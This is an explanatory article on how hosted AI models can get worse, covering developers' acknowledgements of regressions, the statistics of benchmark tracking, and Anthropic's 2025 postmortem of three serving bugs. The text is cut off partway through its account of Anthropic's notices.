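# When AI Developers Confirm That a Model Got Worse, and How Much the Confirmation Proves

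## What counts as a regression, and what a developer can confirm

A regression is a drop in the quality of an AI model or product that people already use. The term comes from software engineering, where it means that an update broke something that used to work. Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini are exposed to regressions because they don't have their own copy of the model. It is kept on the servers of the developer that trained it or a provider that runs it for customers, and that company can change the model or the system around it at any time. The developer and the provider are often the same company.

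Users have complained about models getting worse since at least 2023, when many became convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had declined. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) presents a poll by the website Android Authority in which over 60% of more than 1,200 voters thought Gemini had got worse in recent months. This is an outside report, meaning a public claim of a regression by someone who does not work for the developer. The poll measures the impressions of readers who chose to vote. It doesn't establish whether Gemini's answers actually declined, and only Google holds the full records.

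A developer's public statement is an acknowledgement if it accepts that something was wrong, but it is a confirmation only if it covers the specific drop that people reported. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) included a statement from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that it had resolved two bugs affecting Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 and was still investigating reports about Claude Opus 4.1. For people who had complained about Opus 4.1, this was an acknowledgement but not a confirmation, because the bugs it described affected other models.

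### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test. The request passes through six layers before an answer comes back, and the company can change any of them without changing the model's displayed name.

The programmer uses the model through a product, which may be a website, a phone app or a command-line tool. The product sets the default model and its reasoning effort, which is how long it thinks before it answers or acts. Other customers reach the model directly through an API, an interface for software, so two users of the same model may have quite different configurations. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored the public documentation of nine developers that sell access to their own models. Seven also ran a comparable chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed which dated version of a model its chatbot was using.

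The product then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Changing a few lines of it can affect every conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt on three occasions in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other.

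A harness is the program that gives a model instructions, tools and memory. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. The harness controls which files and parts of the conversation reach the model. When a conversation has nearly filled the space the model can read, Codex has the model summarise it, clears the original and continues from the summary, which its engineers call compaction. Tibo (2025), writing for OpenAI's Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Developers also give harnesses their own updates. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement includes a new version of the Codex harness, released with the model to make it faster at operating a computer.

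On the provider's side, routing software picks the machines that will handle the request, and sometimes the variant of the model. Safety filters may also act at this stage. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model can respond differently on the two services. Outsiders know very little about routing. Abraham and Bucknall left it out of their measurements because no provider in their sample discloses a request's route in its API responses.

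The inference stack is the hardware and software that run the model and produce text. Anthropic serves Claude on three hardware platforms, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) includes developers' comments on how difficult this is. Providers can also store a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and computation. Engineers call this quantization, and it can alter the output. Abraham and Bucknall reasonably count it as a change to the model itself, since it changes the numbers slightly. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, discloses that it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same model.

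Finally, developers can change the weights, the numbers that training sets and that make up the model itself. They do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of examples, or by swapping in a different set of weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also lists distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The name a customer types doesn't reliably show whether any of this has happened. Some names are aliases, which the developer can point at a new version at any time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A snapshot name, often one with a date in it, should refer to one fixed version. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a list showing which snapshot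 each alias currently stands for, and none gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering them is the one described in the developer's published safety tests.

A customer who asks for a snapshot therefore relies on the developer's word, and even if the weights stay fixed, the provider can change the machines and filters around them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where a company that uses someone else's code receives numbered versions, tests them and decides when to adopt them.

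### What users mean by "it got worse"

People may say a model "got worse" when it has lost an ability, when its behaviour has changed, when they have had a run of bad luck, or when their own tasks or expectations have changed.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (July 2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished a model's ability, which is what it can do when prompted in the best way, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. They argued that models acquire their abilities in pre-training, which is so long and expensive that developers never repeat it for the same model. Fine-tuning is cheap and done regularly, and it can bring out an ability or suppress it. Ability should therefore stay roughly steady after release while behaviour changes.

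Their example was a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who had asked the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime and found a large drop in correct answers. All 500 numbers were prime, so Narayanan and Kapoor also tried 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", and in most cases neither did the divisions needed to find out. That change takes the score from very high to very low on a test made only of primes, but both versions would get about half right on an equal mix of primes and composites. This is no better than guessing, so GPT-4 had little ability at this task to begin with.

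OpenAI found something closer to a loss of ability in October 2025, when its engineers tested Codex on each type of hardware that served it. Some older machines did slightly worse, and the company removed them. Users whose requests went to those machines presumably could not have made up the difference by rewording their prompts. The weights were intact, but the system as served could do a little less. The practical test for a hosted model is therefore whether any prompt or setting brings back the old result.

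Changed behaviour can be a regression too. Users learn by trial and error which prompts and routines work, and these may stop working when the model responds differently. Narayanan and Kapoor granted that it is "little comfort" to these users that the model still has the ability. *Test Before You Deploy* gives two typical failures, in which the model refuses requests it used to accept or returns output that another program can no longer read. How bad a change is depends on the use, since the same edit to a model might please a person who reads its answers and break a program that parses them. Zou himself, interviewed for Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, thought it very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

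Random variation needs no change at all. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it normally draws each token by lottery. If z_i is the model's score for token i, the probability of drawing that token is

P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and T, the "temperature", controls how often less likely tokens win. The scores themselves also wobble, because servers process requests in batches whose other contents affect the arithmetic, and because successive requests may go to different chips. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and saw the probabilities fluctuate around their average.

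Random variation alone can have a large effect on a user's experience. If a model completes a certain kind of task 70% of the time and a user gives it five such tasks in a day, the chance that it fails at least three is about 16%. Among ten thousand such users, about 1,600 would have a day that bad even though nothing was wrong with the model, and those are the users most likely to post about it.

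Finally, the user may have changed. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about these models, was sceptical of the GPT-4 complaints. He thought it more likely that people were noticing flaws now that the novelty had worn off (Willison, 2023, *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*). During the complaints about Claude in 2025, some commenters blamed long conversations and growing codebases. Such explanations are hard to check without usage data, which only the developer has. OpenAI examined its usage data in the Codex investigation. It found that session length had held fairly steady but users were connecting more external tools, and simpler setups did better in its tests.

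If only luck, tasks or expectations moved, the outside report is a false alarm, however sincere the person who made it.

### Six claims inside an acknowledgement

A developer that accepts a complaint may be asserting up to six things:

1. Something changed.
2. Quality fell.
3. This was the cause.
4. It affected this many users between these dates.
5. It is fixed.
6. It was not intended.

Any of these can be true while another is false. For example, a change may not lower quality. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI discovered that its software had begun adding two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools. This changed the model's input, but the engineers concluded that it made no difference to performance.

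A fault can be real without being the cause of the complaints. In May 2026 OpenAI's Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, announced that the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" the worse results people were getting from GPT-5.5, as quoted in AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. He confirmed two faults and their repair, but only a possible link to the complaints. To establish that link, a developer would need something like a test that switches the fault on and off and shows a drop of the kind and size that users described.

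A fault that affects a small percentage of requests may affect a large percentage of users. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice in which Anthropic attributed degraded output in "a small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to a bug that lasted from August 5 to September 4. If a fault struck 1% of requests at random, a person who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance of encountering it at least once. If routing kept sending the same people to the faulty machines, far fewer people would be affected, but each of them much more badly. A developer may also add to the list of affected models later, as Anthropic did on September 12 when it added Claude Opus 3 to the second issue in its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025).

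When a developer says a model is fixed, it can only mean the faults it has found. Anthropic had already reported a 56.5-hour problem with Opus 4 and 4.1 when it disclosed the additional bugs in that notice. A user who still saw poor answers after the first repair was not necessarily imagining them.

The claim about intent is the hardest to check from outside, since the evidence is in internal messages and decisions. It is also ambiguous. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it never intentionally degrades model quality because of demand or other factors. A company can say this truthfully and still deliberately cut the model's thinking time to make the product faster, as long as it didn't intend the answers to get worse.

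### From a full report to no answer

The fullest response is a technical report, or postmortem. It addresses all six claims and describes the dates, mechanism and repair in enough detail for outsiders to compare it with what they saw. In a partial finding, the developer acknowledges some faults but leaves the main complaint open. For example, in October 2025 OpenAI's Codex team found several small problems but no "conclusive large issue" that would explain a steady decline.

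A notice may be only a sentence or two on a status page or social network, and its title can mislead. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2*, posted on November 27, 2026, reports "elevated errors" on requests, though its title sounds like an admission of worse answers. A request that returns an error is an outage for that user, and the notice confirms nothing about the quality of the answers that did arrive.

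Developers sometimes add detail to a short notice over time. Anthropic's incident report of September 2025 began as a notice that the company was investigating. On September 12 Anthropic announced there that it had identified root causes, and by September 17 it had added a link to a full postmortem. Someone who judged Anthropic's candour in the first week would have had much less evidence.

Some companies neither confirm nor deny a suspected change. In mid-2025 Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about changes that the team suspected from its measurements. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

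A denial rejects one or more of the six claims, and it matters which. A developer can deny making a model worse on purpose without denying that it got worse. A denial that the model was changed, read strictly, covers only the weights. Users never deal with the weights alone, so they can get worse results from an unchanged model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints of spring 2026 to changes in products built around the model, which did not affect the API. Results can also get worse when the company has changed nothing but its customers have moved on to harder work. A company can also replace the weights and leave its users better off, as DeepSeek presumably hoped to do each time it put a new model behind the same name.

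## How outside testers measure a drop, and how small a drop they can see

Outsiders can't inspect the machines that run a hosted model, so they send it the same requests repeatedly and compare the results. Some testers use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a set way of grading the answers, and look for a lower score. Others only check whether the outputs have changed, without grading them. Graded tests look for what users complain about, but their scores are so noisy that it takes thousands of runs to establish a small drop. Ungraded tests cost very little and detect tiny changes, many of which may not matter to anyone.

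### Running the same benchmark every day

MarginLab, which has no affiliation with any AI developer, tests Claude Code every day on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic programming problems. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* cites Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem as the motive. For each task, Claude Code receives a codebase and a description of what needs fixing, and edits the files. Automated tests then check whether the edited code passes. MarginLab calculates the share of 50 tasks that passed and compares it with a baseline, an earlier pass rate that it treats as normal.

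The comparison only works if the tester keeps everything else the same. That includes the tester's computers, because coding agents install software and run programs while they work. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-equipped test machines on another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. A tester who moved to a less powerful server partway through a series of tests might record a drop that no customer experienced.

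Failed runs also complicate testing. The website *Did They Nerf Claude?* tests Claude models twice a day on 50 expert-level science questions. Its operator removed 21 results because the subscription had hit its weekly cap or some answers never came back, and six more because those early runs had used 200 questions.

MarginLab deliberately lets the version of Claude Code vary. It always installs the newest release, so its score reflects what a customer with the latest version gets from the model and harness together. If the score falls, either could be the cause.

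The choice of benchmark also matters, though less than it does for ranking models. OpenAI concluded that an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, no longer gave a meaningful signal, partly because of contamination (its problems or their solutions had appeared in models' training data). It encouraged testers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. A regression test compares a model with itself, so contamination inflates both scores. But a model may still reproduce memorised solutions after it has become worse at fresh problems, which could hide the drop. MarginLab uses a subset of tasks that it considers resistant to contamination.

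### From 50 runs to 4,300

Suppose that Claude Code would pass 56% of such tasks in the long run. A day's test of 50 tasks will seldom produce exactly 28 passes, for the same reason that 50 coin tosses seldom produce exactly 25 heads. The usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the pass rate and n is the number of runs. The square root is the standard error, a typical distance between the measured rate and the long-run rate. Multiplying by 1.96 widens it enough to cover about 95% of samples. With p = 0.56 and n = 50 the margin is 13.8 points, so an unchanged Claude Code would usually score anywhere from 42% to 70%.

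Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's thresholds as 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The formula gives 5.2 and 2.6 for the two larger samples, so MarginLab presumably calculates those thresholds a little differently.

These margins apply to one score. A regression is a difference between two scores, and both contain error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two separately measured scores A and B as

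SE(A − B) = sqrt(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

With 50 runs each day, the margin of error on the difference between two days grows to about 19 percentage points. If MarginLab's measured pass rate fell from 60% on Monday to 44% on Tuesday, that would not be good evidence that anything had changed.

Even this understates the number of runs a tester needs. A true fall exactly as large as the margin would show up as significant only about half the time, since random error is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. Statisticians commonly ask for 80% power, meaning that the test should detect a real fall four times in five. The number of runs needed on each side is then

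n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 56% to 53% takes about 4,300 independent runs before the change and another 4,300 after it. At 50 runs a day, each set takes 86 days.

| Runs on each side | Days at 50 runs a day | Margin on one score | Smallest fall from 56% detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | ±13.8 points | 27 points |
| 350 | 7 | ±5.2 points | 10.5 points |
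| 1,500 | 30 | ±2.5 points | 5 points |
| 4,300 | 86 | ±1.5 points | 3 points |

A tester who checks every day will also get false alarms. At the customary 5% significance level, an unchanged model will produce a "significant" result on about 18 days a year, and about nine of those will look like declines. Posting each apparent decline would make it seem that the model was getting worse. To cut the false alarms to about one a year, MarginLab would have to ignore any daily movement of less than 21 points, even if it knew the baseline exactly.

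Testers can detect smaller drops by using the same tasks before and after. Tasks that the model always passes or always fails add no noise when the set is repeated. Miller, who works at Anthropic, separates the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance in a model's answers to the same question. In his example, where difficulty runs evenly from trivial to impossible, the choice of questions contributes a third of the total variance, which reusing the questions removes. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the remaining variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the two methods together can reduce the standard error on a set of 164 questions from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

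The remaining noise is considerable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature setting ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Across the combinations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, whereas the simple formula predicts about 2.1 for a pass rate near 34%. At 1.5 points, a tester could detect a three-point fall with four runs of the 500 tasks on each side. That is 2,000 attempts per side instead of 4,300, but it would still take forty days per side at MarginLab's pace.

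Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose its most likely token, did not remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two such runs on a task in Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model wrote "Let me search" in the first run and searched a single file, but wrote "Let me check" in the second and searched a whole directory. The first run put new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. People now use coding agents for long tasks, which give small differences like this more time to grow.

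Even the better figures may be optimistic. Repeating fifty tasks for a year precisely measures performance on those tasks, but a customer's work may depend on skills that none of them tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software produces standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, a stated margin of 2.5 points would actually be between 4 and 6 points.

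### MarginLab and the January 2026 fault

At the end of January 2026, MarginLab's tracker showed that Claude Code's score, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the model, had fallen from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 30 days. The person who posted the tracker to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, called the drop statistically significant. The post drew hundreds of comments, many from users who felt that the drop confirmed their own experience.

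Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, was more cautious. He thought much of the movement in MarginLab's score could come from running only 50 tasks, once a day. He would have run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. The tracker's operator had estimated that its daily test would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, and was using a $200-a-month subscription instead. At the same API price per task, Press's version would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

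Press also mentioned overloaded servers as a source of random variation. Several people objected that a tracker should record that variation, and they had a point. A user can see an error from a busy server and try again. But if heavy demand leads the provider to send requests to a system that gives worse answers, the user has suffered a regression, even if it lasts only an afternoon. A test run at the same time each day could miss it.

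His criticism of the sample size applies mainly to the daily scores. The 30-day figure pooled up to 1,500 runs, which gives a margin of about 2.5 points, so 54% would be significantly below 58% if the baseline were exact. But the baseline was also a measurement, and another commenter complained that MarginLab seemed to ignore its error. If the baseline also used 1,500 runs, the margin on the difference would be about 3.5 points, and the four-point drop would just exceed it. But commenters noticed that the chart began only on January 8, which left enough time for about 1,100 runs. With 1,100 runs in both the baseline and the 30-day figure, the margin is 4.1 points. The evidence for a decline was therefore borderline, though reusing the same tasks every day would strengthen it somewhat.

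Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, then thanked the poster in the discussion and said the team had fixed a fault in the Claude Code harness. He said the fault dated from January 26 and the team had rolled it back on January 28, as soon as they found it. He advised users to update.

This does not amount to Anthropic confirming MarginLab's result, because the dates don't fit. For a fault to lower a 30-day average by four points, the daily scores must fall by a total of 4 × 30 = 120 points across the days when it is active. If it affected two daily tests, each score would have to fall by 60 points, which is impossible from a baseline of 58%. If it affected three, each would have to fall by 40 points, to 18%, which would have been obvious even with a daily margin of 14 points. Counting only the 22 days since January 8 reduces the required falls to 44 and 29 points, which would still be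 hard to overlook. One commenter, antirez, instead described a small drop that went up and down.

The fault could have caused part of the four-point drop. A 20-point fall on three days would lower the 30-day average by two points, and the other two would be due to chance or some other change. Thariq's reply doesn't give the size of the effect, so outsiders can't tell how much the fault contributed.

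Anthropic's reply confirms a fault, its dates and its repair. It strongly supports a complaint that Claude Code had become worse on January 27. It only acknowledges the month-long decline, without confirming or denying that it happened. The rest of the decline might have been due to chance or to other Claude Code updates that month, since MarginLab installed each new release.

### The BridgeBench claim

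A much weaker measurement attracted similar attention in April 2026. BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, announced on X that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", gaming slang for weakened. The model's score on the benchmark's test for hallucination, or making things up, had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week, and its rank had fallen from second to tenth. On April 12, bratao (2026) shared the claim on Hacker News in *Claude Opus 4.6 accuracy on BridgeBench hallucination test drops*, and a commenter said the benchmark's website didn't seem to give a sample size.

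The main problem with the BridgeBench comparison was sample size. In *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, Okoth (2026) reports that Paul Calcraft, a computer scientist, examined the underlying results and found that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, Opus 4.6 fell from 87.6% to 85.4%. Most of that difference came from a single fabrication, and BridgeMind had not repeated any of the runs.

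If all 30 tasks counted equally, the model must have averaged about 64% on the 24 new ones. They were evidently harder for it, and adding harder tasks lowers a score even when the model stays the same. (The first test's six tasks should average 83.3%, not 87.6%, so Calcraft may have been using a different way of scoring them. Okoth doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

Six tasks would have been far too few in any case. If each were a simple pass or fail, the margin of error on a score of 83.3% would be about 30 points, and one extra failure would lower the score by 17 points.

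BridgeMind's failed measurement doesn't show that users' complaints were unfounded. A fall of 2.2 points on six tasks is compatible with no change, but also with a serious decline that six tasks were too few to reveal. Users were reporting shorter answers and shallower reasoning at the time, and some had a different kind of evidence, from analysing the logs of thousands of Claude Code sessions. Anthropic had issued no statement on the BridgeBench claim by April 13, but its silence was weak evidence either way. A developer could truthfully have rejected BridgeMind's figures even while a real fault was affecting its customers.

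### Tests that detect any change

A benchmark throws away most of the information in a model's output because it reduces each long answer to a pass or a fail. Some APIs also return the log probabilities from which the model drew each token. Chauvin and colleagues showed that these reveal changes far too small for a benchmark to detect.

Their test sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. It records the log probabilities of the leading candidates for that token, and repeats the request until it has a set of responses from an earlier period and a set from a later one. It then averages each token's log probability within each set and calculates

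S = (1/m) × Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

where m is the number of different tokens that appeared, and a_i and b_i are the earlier and later averages for token i. Since the probabilities wobble even when nobody has changed anything, S is never exactly zero. To find out how large it gets by chance, the researchers pool all the responses, shuffle them into two random groups and recalculate S, many times over. If hardly any of the shuffled values reach the real one, the two periods probably differ.

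The researchers first tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Their test reliably detected the deletion of about one in a thousand of a model's weights, whereas a test made of 100 algebra questions needed a deletion of about one in sixteen. The researchers' test could also detect a single step of fine-tuning. Using it to check one model every hour for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. DailyBench, a public project that tested five models on a benchmark four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

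The team monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only when S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers. Fireworks AI had nine across its 14 monitored endpoints, Chutes had 11 across 71, and OpenAI had none across 19. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which customers might have expected to stay the same.

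OpenAI's clean result covers its API but not ChatGPT. Anthropic and Google were not among the ten providers. The method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

A later method called B3IT, which *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* introduces, works from the text alone. It depends on finding prompts for which the model's two best candidates for the next token are almost exactly tied. Under the formula for drawing tokens, the ratio between the probabilities of tokens A and B is

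P(A)/P(B) = exp((z_A − z_B)/T)

Suppose two possible next tokens, A and B, have equal scores, and a small change to the model moves A's score 0.01 above B's. At a temperature of 1, the odds shift from even to about 50.2 against 49.8, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, they shift to about 22,000 to 1, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now produces the same one almost every time.

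To find such prompts, the tester sends random inputs three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps any that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial APIs in the study. The tester then sends those prompts repeatedly to measure how often each answer appears, and measures again later to see whether the frequencies have changed. The researchers tried B3IT on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only text.

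Neither method measures quality, so an improvement would set off the alarm too. The alarm would look much the same whether a provider had installed new chips, updated its software, fine-tuned the model or compressed its weights. The cause may even be harmless, as with one of the changes at Chutes. The tokens in the reply changed but their probabilities did not, probably because Chutes had made a superficial adjustment to the software that converts between text and tokens.

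A real decline can also go undetected. To save computation at busy times, a provider could make the model more likely to end its answers early. This wouldn't change the first token, so a test that checks only that token would miss it. A test that calls the API directly bypasses the customer's harness, so it would also miss a fault there, like the one in Claude Code on January 26.

Only the provider can say what caused an alarm. When Chauvin and colleagues asked, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. Nebius did say that it makes changes regularly, which makes it more plausible that the test had detected real changes there but doesn't confirm any particular one. None of the four companies said whether its customers had received worse answers.

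An alarm is still useful to someone who runs a benchmark because it supplies a date. The tester can compare all the runs before that date with all the runs after it, instead of testing for a drop every day and sorting through 18 false alarms a year. This requires benchmark results collected before the change happened.

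## Faults in the systems that run the model: Claude in August and September 2025

Users complained for weeks in the late summer of 2025 that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on September 17, attributes the problems to three separate faults in the systems that run the model. Anthropic had already issued shorter notices on August 29, September 9 and September 12, and its account of the causes and their extent changed during that time.

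Customers use Claude through Anthropic's own apps and API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, so a mistake in the code for one may not affect customers served by the others. Two of the three faults arose on TPUs and affected only Anthropic's own service.

### Short requests on long-context servers

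A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. On August 12, Anthropic raised Sonnet 4's context window from 200,000 tokens to a million (Willison, 2025, *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*). It had set up separate servers for the longer window before the launch. From August 5, its routing software mistakenly sent some short requests to those servers, and the answers to those requests were worse.

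The mistake affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4. It finished the rollout on its own platform and Vertex AI by September 16, and on Bedrock by September 18.

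The postmortem doesn't explain why servers built for long requests would do badly on short ones. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guessed that those servers ran a version of the model with different training. They may instead have run the same weights with software that handled them differently. Developers can extend a context window by rescaling how a model encodes each word's position, and a fixed rescaling, applied to texts of every length, can make the model slightly worse at short ones. If Kellogg was right, some customers were getting different weights under the name Sonnet 4, and "infrastructure bug" describes only how their requests were sent to those weights.

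### Stray characters

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its API. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

A model can produce an out-of-place token even if its weights are intact, because ordinary software turns the model's scores into a choice of token. Suppose a Thai token has a one-in-a-million chance of coming next in an English sentence. At a temperature of 1, an error that added 14 to its score would multiply its odds by about 1.2 million and make it the most likely token. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the real errors or the share of requests that contained them.

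The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. The company also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Of the three faults, this was the easiest for users to recognise, because Claude would hardly ever switch to Thai by chance without it.

### A compiler bug in choosing the next token

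The third fault was the hardest to find. Claude picks each token at random, weighted by probability, after the software excludes the very unlikely ones. In this step, called top-p sampling, the software ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread across dozens of chips, and ranking them takes time. To save time, Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly but can make some mistakes among the least probable ones.

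In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They patched the problem and later traced it to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated its probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed.

As a simplified example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.413, and a 32-bit step sets that value as the minimum a token needs to remain eligible for selection. The 16-bit format that Anthropic used rounds 0.413 to about 0.4121. A later step that compares the rounded figure with the minimum will discard the most probable token.

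On August 26, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that corrected the mismatch, and removed the December patch because it seemed unnecessary. But the patch had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k. The operation sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together).

Losing the top token can do a lot of damage. Suppose the right next token has a probability of 90% and the runner-up 6%. If the software loses the right token, the runner-up's probability rises to about 60%. In code, that could mean a wrong variable name or a call to the wrong function.

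Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It then noticed that complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same bug, and reversed the change for that model on September 12. The engineers could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. They also replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which was slightly less efficient.

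### Why some users saw nothing wrong

The misrouting is the only one of the three faults for which Anthropic published percentages. At the initial rate of 0.8%, a user who made 100 independent requests had a 55% chance of at least one misrouted request:

1 − (1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 0.55

But the requests were not independent. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", which means that once the wrong server had handled a request, the follow-ups were likely to go to the same server. The table shows how far this could concentrate the errors if 10,000 users sent 100 requests each and 0.8% of the million requests went to the wrong servers:

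| How the software assigns servers | Users with at least one misrouted request | Misrouted requests per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each request | about 5,520 | 1.4 |
| Once for every ten requests | about 770 | 10 |
| Once for each user | 80 | 100 |

In the first row, more than half of users encounter the fault, but most of them would dismiss one poor answer in a hundred as bad luck. In the last row, 80 users find that Claude has become worse at everything, while the other 9,920 see no change and may well tell them that they are imagining it. Anthropic's routing was presumably somewhere between these extremes, since Anthropic said only that follow-ups were likely to reach the same server.

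Anthropic also disclosed that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. That is a large share, but smaller than one would expect if the errors had been independent. A coding agent sends a new request each time it reads a file or runs a test, so a regular user can make hundreds in a month. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted throughout the period, independently of one another, a user who made 500 would have a 98% chance of at least one error, and a user who made only 44 would have a 30% chance. Some users must have made very few requests, or used Opus instead of Sonnet, but sticky routing probably explains much of the gap.

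The 30% figure is therefore credible as the share of people who encountered the fault at least once. It doesn't show how many were noticeably affected, because it counts someone with a single misrouted message the same as someone who lost a week's work. Anthropic didn't publish how the misrouted messages were distributed among users, or say exactly which dates "the period" covers.

The rate of misrouting also depended on where people bought access. On Bedrock, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Vertex AI, it affected fewer than 0.0004%, so a customer who made 1,000 requests there had at most a 0.4% chance of encountering it. A programmer using Vertex AI could truthfully report that Claude was fine during the same week that a Claude Code subscriber found it unusable.

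### Four statements in three weeks

IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) preserves the first notice, which Anthropic posted on August 29. Anthropic acknowledged that for two and a half days Opus 4.1 had given worse answers to some requests, and blamed "a rollout of our inference stack". Users might have seen "lower intelligence", malformed answers or trouble with tools in Claude Code. Anthropic added that Opus 4 had the same problem. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought the notice remarkable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

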